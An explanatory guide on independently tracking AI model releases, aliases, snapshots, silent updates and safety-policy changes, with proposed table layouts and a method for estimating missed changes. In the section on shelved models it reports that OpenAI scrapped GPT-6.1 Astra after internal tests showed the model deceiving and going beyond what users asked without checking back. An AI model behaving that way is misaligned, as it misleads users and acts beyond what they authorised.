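# Independent Tracking of AI Model Releases, Aliases and Safety Policy Changes

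## What a model name refers to and who keeps records of it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep changing them after launch. They release new versions, rename or withdraw old ones, and adjust the software around them. They also revise their published rules for testing the models and for how customers may use them. Independent tracking means recording these changes from outside the companies, using public web pages and the interfaces that let anyone send a model a question. Researchers need these records to repeat one another's tests, and regulators and journalists need them to compare what a company promised with what it did.

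The same model name can refer to several set-ups, which may give different results. Suppose a paper reports that its authors tested "GPT-5", which OpenAI released in August 2025. They may have typed their questions into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, where software chose which of several GPT-5 models would answer. Or they may have written a program that called OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software uses a model. The program had to send an exact string called the model identifier, and either `gpt-5` or `gpt-5-2025-08-07` would have worked.

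### Weights, deployed systems and names

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. Weights are stored in files, which can remain unchanged for years. Most users interact with a deployed system rather than with the files themselves. The system combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), safety classifiers (usually smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), routing that sends each request to one model or another, tools such as web search, and the software that runs everything. A researcher who calls a model through an API therefore measures the system's behaviour, even if the research question is about the weights.

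"GPT-5" is a family name, a product label that covers several models. The identifier `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a snapshot, one fixed version of the weights, and OpenAI is not supposed to reassign the identifier to another version. An alias is an identifier that the developer can move from one snapshot to another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to their models, traced this alias through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Two papers that name `deepseek-chat`, one from mid-2024 and one from late 2025, almost certainly describe different models, even if both teams copied the identifier correctly.

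Developers offer aliases so that a customer's program gets the newer model without anyone editing the code. A researcher usually wants the model to stay the same, and so pins it, which means calling it by its snapshot identifier. The format of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. A date normally marks a snapshot, but since the Claude 4.6 generation Anthropic has given its fixed snapshots undated identifiers, and only the company's documentation distinguishes these from aliases.

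Pinning to a snapshot identifier also gives users a commitment only about the model's weights. The developer can still change other parts of the deployed system without changing the identifier.

### Where a released model can change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers, according to where in the deployed system they occur.

The model layer is the weights. A developer may train them further, or replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, also changes this layer. It saves memory and money and can slightly alter the answers. Hosts, the companies that serve a model to users whether or not they developed it, choose their own precision. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` in MXFP4, a compact number format. Groq serves the same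 model but does not disclose the precision.

Changes at the system layer do not change the model's weights. They include a new system prompt, a stricter classifier, different routing, new tools, different documents that the software retrieves and adds to a request, and more or less computation for each answer. Such changes can matter as much to a user as retraining. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a request to the same GPT-5 snapshot can succeed at one company and fail at the other. A researcher counting refusals on both services would get different numbers and might wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

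The surface layer is the product through which a person reaches the model. A developer's chatbot and API can share a family name but differ in version, system prompt or classifiers, and a chatbot can switch to another model mid-conversation. Results from ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence about what a business gets from OpenAI's API, and vice versa.

The layers are hard to tell apart from outside. If a model starts to refuse questions that it answered last month, the cause might be new weights, a new classifier or a router that now sends those questions to a more cautious model. Abraham and Bucknall concede that when a company serves a model only through its own API, outsiders cannot directly tell which part has changed. They also observe that current AI regulation applies mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system around it.

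A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall use that test when they score companies, alongside a looser description of an undisclosed change that "materially affects user-facing behavior". The version-and-date test is more useful for record-keeping because anyone can check whether a notice contains both details, whereas people will disagree about what is material. It also covers partly disclosed changes, such as when a blog post announces that a chatbot has become friendlier but doesn't give the version or date. An update counts as silent even if the company may have good reasons not to disclose it, such as when it tightens a classifier against a new attack.

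Silent updates are a problem with hosted models. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for download, so a researcher can keep a copy that nobody else can alter. A researcher who uses one of these models through a host, however, cannot be sure that it hasn't changed.

### The documents that accompany a model

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, normally released with the model. Google and some other developers call it a model card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is forty pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred. OpenAI reported its GPT-5 safety results under the labels `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but did not specify which dated snapshot it had tested, so readers can't tell from the report exactly which version the results describe.

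A safety framework sets out how a developer will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from the same month. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks and six signatories, including Mistral, that had not yet published one.

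These frameworks began as voluntary statements but now have some legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on its signatories. The companies still write most of the content, so the exact wording on a given date is worth preserving.

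A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a developer's models, and it generally covers the whole service. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that ties its policy to particular model versions. A new policy can therefore change the permitted uses of a model whose weights and identifier have stayed the same, so a tracker has to record policy changes and model changes separately.

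### Who keeps the records

Developers keep the first record, in changelogs and release notes. Only they know everything that changed, but they also have an interest in how the changes look. Their notes tend to cover launches and prices well but cover changes in the behaviour of existing models poorly.

The largest independent record of models covered here is Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a free dataset of more than two thousand machine learning models. Epoch AI is a research group that studies long-run trends in AI, so the dataset gives special attention to historically notable models and those that took the most computation to train. It is more useful for studying how training has grown since 2015 than for finding the day an alias moved to a different model.

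The organisations that record policies have quite different motives. The Midas Project is an American watchdog nonprofit that refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Its Watchtower site logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Changes are easier to verify, because anyone can compare the two texts, while a violation usually depends on how one interprets what the text required. The project has a firm view on whether companies keep their commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on Watchtower to argue that companies put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict, and describes their standards as "largely inadequate". Refusing the companies' money removes one source of bias, but a watchdog that depends on donations still has a reason to find wrongdoing.

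Open Terms Archive publishes fewer judgements. It stores successive versions of online services' terms, and for its current collection on generative AI it checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day from a server in Bremen, Germany. It also promotes a cause, the transparency and accountability of digital services, but because it archives texts, this is likely to affect which documents it follows more than what each record contains. The collection covers terms for the European Union, and a company may offer different terms elsewhere.

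Commercial trackers sell a similar service to businesses. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks the policies of 59 AI platforms and labels each change by severity. A firm that sells alerts has a reason to make changes sound important, but ConductAtlas does not always do so. In a May 2026 entry on OpenAI's safety page, it described the revision as one of formatting or clarity, with no material effect (ConductAtlas, 2026). The paywall is a more practical problem. The company advertises its full record as free to browse, but on that entry only subscribers paying at least $19 a month could see the sentence-by-sentence comparison of old and new text, which a sceptical reader most needs. Commercial lists of model releases call for similar care, particularly where the firm behind the list also sells access to the models on it.

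METR's *Published company policies* is the most convenient index of safety frameworks. It gives version histories, including nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. METR helped to invent these frameworks, has written sample drafts and offers to advise companies that want one, so it has some stake in their success as a form of governance, though it states that listing a policy is not an endorsement. This stake matters little for a list of versions and dates, but it would matter more if METR were grading the frameworks.

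Several other groups do grade them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, publishes a regular index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the July 2026 edition, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. Only five of the companies had completed the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information on Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. Neither point shows that a grade is wrong, but both are reasons to look at the evidence behind the grades. For example, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found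 that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, which a reader can check in the frameworks themselves.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes formal risk management for AI, rates companies on how well they practise it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is narrower, scoring twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. It is also easier to check, because it gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, measures how much developers disclose, so a company can score well by publishing a great deal about a risky model.

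Lists of trackers also include two smaller projects. AI Lab Watch, a one-person effort by Zach Stein-Perlman, rated companies on the steps they had taken to improve safety. Seoul Tracker, which The Midas Project hosts, graded companies on the promises they made at the 2024 summit.

| Record | What it covers | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' changelogs | Launches, prices, some behaviour changes | Varies by developer |
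| Epoch AI | More than 2,000 models | Daily updates as of June 2026 |
| Watchtower (The Midas Project) | Changes to safety policies, alleged violations | 2026, after 20 March |
| Open Terms Archive, current AI collection | 56 documents from 12 services | Running, no end date |
| ConductAtlas | Policies of 59 platforms | Autumn 2026 |
| METR | Safety frameworks and their versions | May 2026 or later |
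| Future of Life Institute | Grades for nine companies | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Ratings of risk management | 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Scores for disclosure | 2025 edition |
| AI Lab Watch | Ratings of safety measures | 2025 |
| Seoul Tracker | Grades on the Seoul promises | 2025 |

The table gives the date of the latest firm evidence of activity for each record, and a record may well have continued after that date. It is less clear whether anyone was still updating AI Lab Watch or Seoul Tracker in late 2026. Both were in circulation in 2025, and when Seoul Tracker launched that February, its maker planned to keep it current. Projects that depend on one person are especially likely to lapse without notice.

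An orderly handover from one collection to another can still leave gaps in the record. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, an earlier collection that a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris began and volunteers later took over, tracked 141 documents from 48 services, including some under Chinese jurisdiction. It stopped on 1 December 2025, three weeks after the current collection of 12 services had started. For most of the 48, the archive's record of changes therefore ends on that day. The older copies are still good evidence for the period they cover, but the lack of later entries shows only that the checking stopped. The companies may have rewritten their terms many times since.

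## Deciding what to include and finding what is missing

Readers can interpret a gap in a tracker's records only if they know what the tracker was meant to cover. Its maintainers therefore have to decide and write down which developers to follow, what counts as a release, and when a changed model gets its own entry.

Which developers to include depends on what the record is for. A tracker meant to check companies against the promises they made in Seoul can start with the sixteen signatories. One meant to help researchers repeat tests needs to cover the models that appear in papers, and probably the main hosts of open-weight models too. The tracker should publish the dates when it started and, where relevant, stopped following each company. Otherwise a company added in September 2026 will look as if it had changed nothing before then.

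Trackers need their own definition of a release, because developers' notices do not supply one. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 29 September 2026 lists a new model called GPT-6.1 Sol, a faster mode for the existing GPT-6 Astra, and web browser use for agents built on the company's API, all labelled "Feature". A workable rule is that a release happens when someone outside the company can first use a model under a new identifier. This includes restricted launches such as GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI opened only to approved organisations. The faster mode for GPT-6 Astra is not a release under this rule, but it still belongs in the record as a change to an existing system.

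Names are a poor guide to whether a model is new or only a new version of an existing one. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a scheme in which the number marks a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of ability and price that "can advance on their own cadence". OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The second might be a separately trained model or a light revision of the first, and the changelog entry does not describe how their weights are related. A tracker doesn't need to decide which it is if it gives every new identifier its own entry and uses a separate field to group entries into families.

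Changes to a model that keeps its identifier need a different kind of entry. On 25 September OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The identifiers stayed the same, and the company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A list of models would miss this fix, even though image tests run before and after it may not be comparable.

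### Epoch AI's selection rules

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for an entry in its database. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must include a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine with no paper of its own, because other sources confirm its existence. The training requirement excludes purely theoretical work, such as a historically important thesis on the theory of such machines.

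Epoch then marks some entries as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models);
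- comparable historical significance, or equal notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The cost criterion becomes stricter once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, since 1% of $100 million is $1 million. The last criterion leaves room for judgement, so two careful people could produce somewhat different lists.

The database has grown since its 2025 description. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Records*, an undated page that describes the fields, gives a total of 3,731. Of these, 1,128 have at least one notability criterion entered. The fields cover bibliographic details, facts about training, and notes on the evidence, including how confident Epoch is in its estimates. Almost every entry links to a source, but only 1,429 have a figure for training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. Many figures are missing because developers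 don't publish the information.

Epoch's public pages also give different versions of some rules. The documentation requires more than 5,000 citations for a highly cited model, while the database's main page still gives 1,000. The documentation defines a frontier model as one of the five largest by training compute at its release, but the main page uses the top ten. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its documentation lists revisions in June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. The July revision widened the documentation from notable models to all models, but no entry mentions a new citation threshold. Someone comparing the number of notable models in old and new downloads could mistake a change in Epoch's rules for a change in the field. Trackers can prevent this by dating their own rules and keeping the old versions, as they do for the companies they follow.

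### One name for two snapshots

Each entry in a database needs a primary key, a value that no other entry shares. Epoch AI uses the model's best-known name. This suits research on trends because papers and news reports use that name, and many older models never had an API identifier. It also fits Epoch's practice of preferring the version that used the most compute when a family has several sizes or checkpoints (copies saved during training). The *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier Epoch manual last edited in February 2024, describes a flag that excluded smaller family members from statistical analysis so that one design would not count several times. A dozen near-identical entries for one family would distort an estimate of how fast training compute has grown.

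A model's best-known name doesn't work as a key when the developer sells two snapshots under it. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (`claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620`) and another in October 2024, which Epoch AI calls "the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet". If the key is "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", the second model either has no entry or overwrites the first model's entry.

Epoch can get round this by adding to the name, as in a table that lists "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)" as a model. The month separates the entries, but a program can't use that label to call the model through Google's API. Epoch handles the problem better in its benchmark data, which has separate columns for the model, the version identifier, the version's release date and the model's group. For example, one entry for GPT-5 nano has the version identifier `gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07_high`. The first part is OpenAI's dated identifier,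 and the ending shows that Epoch ran the model at its high setting. A tracker should still store the two parts separately, because only the first identifies the model to the API.

### What each entry should contain

A version-level record works best as two linked tables, one for versions and one for changes. Each version should have a record number that the tracker assigns and never reuses. The model identifier isn't enough as a key, because two hosts may use different identifiers for the same weights, and a model that is never released to customers may have no public identifier.

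The table below gives a layout for the versions, filled in for GPT-5.6 Sol as it stood when it became generally available.

| Field | What to enter | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | The tracker's own permanent number | 0001 |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | OpenAI |
| Host | The company that serves it | OpenAI |
| Family name | The product label | GPT-5.6 |
| Model identifier | The exact string, or empty if unknown | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
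| Identifier type | Snapshot, alias or unclear | Snapshot |
| Known aliases | Other strings that lead to it | `gpt-5.6` |
| Status | Current stage, with the date it began | Generally available, 9 July 2026 |
| Announcement date | When the developer first made it public | 26 June 2026 |
| Availability dates | When each group of users got access | Partners 26 June, general 9 July 2026 |
| Safety document | The matching system card and its date | GPT-5.6 Preview system card, June 2026 |
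| Evidence | Links to stored captures | Announcement, changelog, model page |
| Last checked | The tracker's most recent check | Filled in at each check |

The identifier type should follow the developer's description of how the identifier behaves, because developers use the word "snapshot" loosely. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6-sol` as the default snapshot and `gpt-5.6` as an alias that points to it. But in its changelog, the company also calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, while explaining that the underlying model will change regularly. By the definition used here, `chat-latest` is an alias, and it needs a separate history of the models it points to over time.

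The second table holds one row for each change. Each row should give the record number of the affected version, a description of what changed, the old and new values where known, the layer involved (model, system, surface or unclear), the relevant dates and a link to the evidence. The layer for the image fix of 25 September should be "unclear", because OpenAI attributed the problem to image encoding without specifying which component it had repaired. If one notice covers two models, as this one did, the tracker should link the change to both versions but count it once.

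The "last checked" field separates a model that hasn't changed from one that nobody has looked at. Epoch's earlier manual describes a related field, "Last modified", which updates automatically when someone edits an entry. That helps with auditing the database, but an entry last edited five months ago could still be correct, and only a record of checks shows whether someone has confirmed it.

### Four dates for one change

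Epoch has one main date field, which can hold the date of publication, announcement or release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that could be either 26 June 2026, when OpenAI announced the model and opened it to selected partners, or 9 July, when it made the model generally available. The thirteen-day difference matters to someone judging whether an outside researcher could have tested the model on 1 July, though it hardly matters on a chart that runs from 1950 to the present.

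A version-level record should list four dates separately. The announcement date is when the developer made the change public. The availability date is when a given group of users could first use the model, so one model can have several. The effective date is when the change took effect, and the observation date is when the tracker first saw the change.

A developer may announce a change long before it takes effect. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `whisper-1`, which turns speech into text, on 26 February 2027. The tracker can enter the effective date immediately but should not change the model's status to "shut down" until that date arrives and a check confirms the shutdown, because the company may postpone it. Developers sometimes disclose a change only after making it, and a silent update may have no announcement date.

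When a developer gives no effective date, the tracker's own checks can still narrow it down. If a model's documentation page was unchanged on 3 October but different on 10 October, the page changed between those checks, and the record should give that interval instead of a single day. Epoch instead enters the 15th when it knows only the month of a publication, and 1 July when it knows only the year. This makes the dates easy to plot, but a reader can't tell from the date alone whether 15 March is exact or a placeholder. A tracker whose software needs complete dates should add a field showing how precise each date is.

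The observation date should come only from the tracker's own log. If someone fills in September's changes from a changelog in November, copying the effective dates into the observation field would make the tracker look faster than it was. The commercial site BenchLM sensibly leaves its observation field empty so that nobody mistakes an effective date for a detection date. Accurate observation dates also let readers work out the typical delay between a change and its detection.

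### Released, shelved or somewhere in between

The GPT-6.1 family shows why a record needs a status for each model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the launch over concerns researchers had raised during internal tests (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

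A record with a single entry for "GPT-6.1" could list it as shelved on 28 September or released on 29 September, but those events involved different models. A tracker that relied on OpenAI's changelog would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, because the September and October entries list the Sol and Terra releases but not Astra. Trackers had to learn of it from news reports.

Epoch gives models that the public cannot use the accessibility value "Unreleased". That is enough for studying trends, but it groups a shelved model with one due next week and one built only for a company's own staff. A version-level record needs finer categories: announced, limited access, generally available, deprecated (still working but due to be shut down), shut down, shelved and unknown. The tracker should add each new status with its date and keep the earlier ones. If OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Astra, the record should still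 show that the company had shelved it in September.

### Estimating what the record has missed

A tracker with good inclusion rules can still miss models that fit them. Epoch AI runs an automated web search each week, and its staff add models by hand. It aims to include major models within two weeks of release, or within days for the most prominent, but less prominent ones can take months. The database will therefore tend to undercount recent releases. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse for anything before 2010. Epoch's earlier manual offered payment to people who identified missing systems, which is a good way to find obscure models. Web searches and outside contributors are less likely to detect that an alias now points to a different model version, because such a change may produce no paper or news story.

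Comparing two trackers' records gives an estimate of how many changes are missing. Suppose two trackers follow the same developers for a year. Tracker A finds 40 changes and tracker B finds 30, including 24 that A also found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different changes.

The estimate uses A's list to measure how good B is at finding changes. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the changes that occurred, its 30 finds imply a total of 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

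estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

About four changes therefore appear in neither tracker. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from the 46 already found to about 55.

The calculation assumes that the trackers search independently, so B is no more likely to find a change if A has found it. Two trackers that read the same changelogs are not independent. Both will find the changes that developers announce and miss many of the unannounced ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

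Suppose that 20 of the 24 shared changes came from changelogs that both trackers read in full. Those 20 are no evidence of how well either tracker finds changes elsewhere. Without them, A has 20 changes and B has 10, with 4 in common. The formula now gives (20 × 10) ÷ 4 = 50 changes outside the changelogs, and adding back the 20 announced ones makes 70. The trackers have still found only 46, so the estimate of what both missed rises from 4 to 24. This second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on an overlap of four, but it shows that the first could be far too low.

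Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the trackers describe the same change under different names, or one enters the announcement date and the other the effective date, someone comparing the lists may count it twice. Missing two of the 24 matches would raise the estimated total from 50 to about 55. Recording exact identifiers and keeping the two dates separate reduces this risk. Separate estimates for launches and for changes to existing models also help, because launches are much easier to find and their large overlap between trackers can hide poor coverage of everything else.

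The best second tracker for this purpose finds changes by a different method, such as sending models the same questions every week instead of reading announcements. Even then, the estimate covers only changes that at least one of the two methods could detect.

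## Recording versions, aliases and hosts

The identifiers `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` differ by one digit, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot. Only a paper that names the second identifies a fixed set of weights. Nobody can tell this from the strings alone, so a tracker needs each developer's naming rules, the dates when those rules applied, and a history of where every alias pointed.

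### How developers name their models

Anthropic's older snapshots have a date in their names. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed snapshots such as `claude-3-5-haiku-20241022` and `claude-opus-4-1-20250805`, and aliases including `claude-3-5-haiku-latest`, `claude-sonnet-4-0` and `claude-opus-4-1`. Only the first of these aliases is recognizable as one from its name. When Anthropic released a new snapshot of a model, it moved the alias "typically within a week", so for several days the alias could point to either the old or the new snapshot.

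Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that names from the Claude 4.6 generation on now have no date, and that each undated name identifies a specific snapshot. The format is `claude-{name}-{major}-{minor}`, though releases such as `claude-opus-5` omit the minor number. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and that an updated version gets a new identifier. Older aliases still point to the most recent dated snapshot, as `claude-sonnet-4-5` does for Sonnet 4.5.

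Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that names like `claude-sonnet-4-6` always point to the newest version. Abraham and Bucknall make a similar mistake by giving `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias for a dated snapshot. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe identifiers from the 4.6 generation on as immutable, which agrees with Anthropic's documentation. A tracker should follow the documentation, because Anthropic decides how the identifier behaves. Abraham and Bucknall also quote Anthropic as saying that aliases "update over time", but that line comes from the manual for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A tracker should therefore record shortcuts inside a product separately from API aliases.

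The promise about configuration does not cover the serving software. Anthropic says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, such as a change to the router or the safety classifiers.

OpenAI has made a similar change with less explanation. Up to GPT-5.5, the undated name of a main model was normally an alias for a dated snapshot. From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI has left the date out of snapshot names, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as that model's only snapshot. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but its model pages, unlike Anthropic's, don't state that an updated version will always get a new name. The lists on these pages can also be incomplete. OpenAI presents the list on the GPT-5.6 Sol page as covering all available snapshots and aliases, but it includes only `gpt-5.6-sol` and omits the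 alias `gpt-5.6`, which appears in the description at the top of the page.

OpenAI designed some of its model names to point to different models over time. It released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it to a newer model on 16 March, so the number in the name identified the model family but not the exact version. An alias can also cover more than one model. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, describes Daybreak Blue as an alias for "frontier general-purpose models" with safeguards for cybersecurity work. In August, the changelog entry announcing Daybreak Blue gave its identifier as `daybreak-blue-latest`, but by November the same entry gave `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`. A tracker should record both identifiers and the dates it found them, since a customer's old code may contain the first.

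On Google's cloud platform, an automatically updated Gemini alias points to the newest stable version, according to company documentation quoted by Abraham and Bucknall, so a preview release should not change where the alias points. When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2.5, it kept the names `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` but pointed both to the new model, so two papers that report different identifiers may have tested the same weights.

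All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, including xAI and Mistral, offer identifiers that contain a version or a date, but only five document an identifier that customers can pin. A version number in an xAI or Mistral identifier therefore doesn't establish that it is a snapshot, and a tracker should enter "unclear" until it has found a written rule for that identifier. xAI's safety reports refer to families such as Grok 4.1. Mistral was the only company in the sample whose developer changelog included changes to its chatbot's models, so one page can supply evidence for both products.

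The table below classifies some identifiers that are easy to confuse.

| Identifier | Type | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5.5` | Alias | `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, as of July 2026 |
| `gpt-5.6` | Alias | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `gpt-5.6-sol` | Snapshot | Itself |
| `chat-latest` | Alias | A model whose snapshot OpenAI does not name |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Alias | The newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
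| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Snapshot | Itself |
| `deepseek-chat` | Alias | Depends on the date |

### Keeping an alias table

An alias table has one row for each period in which an alias led to one target. When the alias moves, the tracker closes the old row and adds a new one, so that the history survives. Few developers publish such a table themselves, but some notices contain everything it needs. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini`, a voice model, to a newer snapshot and gave the name of the previous one:

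| Alias | Target | Start | End | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-realtime-mini` | `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` | 6 October 2025 | 13 January 2026 | Changelog, 6 October and 13 January |
| `gpt-realtime-mini` | `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15` | 13 January 2026 | Open on 13 November 2026 | Changelog, 13 January |

OpenAI had released the newer snapshot on 15 December, 29 days before it moved the alias. A researcher who called `gpt-realtime-mini` on 20 December still got the October model. The start date of a row therefore has to come from evidence about the alias, because the target's release date can be weeks too early.

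An alias may also never move to the newest snapshot. In July 2026, a user posted a list of OpenAI's aliases and their targets in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on the company's developer forum. The list shows `gpt-4o` pointing to a snapshot from August 2024, although one from November 2024 was still available. A list like this is a good lead, but the tracker should check each row against OpenAI's pages before relying on it. The same user had warned that an earlier table of shutdown dates couldn't be fully verified because OpenAI's notices were ambiguous.

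One of those ambiguities affects the end date. OpenAI's notice of model shutdowns for 2026 listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`, so customers had to guess whether the snapshot would be shut down too. In such a case, the tracker should enter a shutdown date only for the alias and mark the snapshot's status as unclear.

An alias can point to another alias. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, has its own identifier, `openai/gpt-chat-latest`. According to OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: GPT Chat Latest* (2026), it points to OpenAI's `chat-latest`, which points to a model. Each alias needs its own rows because either company can change where its alias points without the other. OpenRouter gives 5 May 2026 as the release date, and the page's web address contains the same date. That is when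 the listing began, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it several times since.

### Finding an alias's target on a past date

Someone reading an old paper usually has an alias, a rough date and little else. The following steps give the best available answer:

1. Write down the exact string, the host, and the date and time of the test with its time zone.
2. Find the host's documentation as it stood on that date, and check whether the string was an alias then.
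3. Read the model field in any stored response. This is the part of an API response that names the model that answered.
4. Find the last move of the alias before the test and the first move after it, and take the target for the period between them.
5. Look for a second source from around the same date, such as a copy of the model's documentation page or an outside log.
6. Enter the most specific target that the evidence supports, which may be a snapshot, only a family, or "unresolved".

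The model field in an API response is useful because it describes that specific request. Some services return a dated identifier there even when the customer sent an alias, but a field that only repeats the alias adds no information. If a test ran on the day an alias moved, the changelog leaves two possible versions, and only a stored response with a dated identifier can distinguish them. The field is still the host's own statement, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, and an outsider cannot check that the weights match the name.

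From now on, a tracker can collect this evidence itself. Many APIs have a model-list endpoint, which returns the identifiers a customer can use. Saving the list every day shows when an identifier appears or disappears, but it can miss an alias moving from one snapshot to another. OpenAI offered both snapshots of `gpt-realtime-mini` before and after 13 January, so a list of names would have looked the same on the 12th and the 14th.

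The tracker should therefore also send a short request to each alias and store the model field with the time. This costs very little. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the documentation page for `chat-latest`, lists a July 2026 price of $5 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $30 per million output tokens. At that price, a ten-token question with a ten-token answer costs 0.035 cents, so daily requests would cost about 13 cents a year and hourly requests about $3.

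Frequent checks matter because developers sometimes undo a change soon after making it. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A tracker that checked weekly could have seen the old version before the deployment and again after the rollback, and so recorded no change.

### What `chat-latest` led to on 10 July 2026

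Suppose a researcher ran a test on 10 July 2026 and recorded only the identifier `chat-latest`. OpenAI released this alias on 5 May, and its changelog has later entries for the alias on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The test therefore falls in the third period, between 24 June and 6 August. The 28 May entry also begins with "Released", so someone who starts from that entry could mistake it for the launch and miss the first 23 days.

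OpenAI did not name a snapshot in any of the five entries. On 7 July, its documentation page for the alias listed only `chat-latest` under the snapshots heading, so the researcher could not have pinned the model.

Other evidence identifies the model family. In June, OpenAI described `chat-latest` as pointing to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, one of its faster models that do little reasoning before they answer. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), an independent log of app changes, has an entry for ChatGPT at 19:01 UTC on the day the alias moved. The two records are consistent, so the researcher very probably tested GPT-5.5 Instant as updated on 24 June. A tracker that relied on Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notices, would have missed the update because that feed has no entries between 28 May and 9 July.

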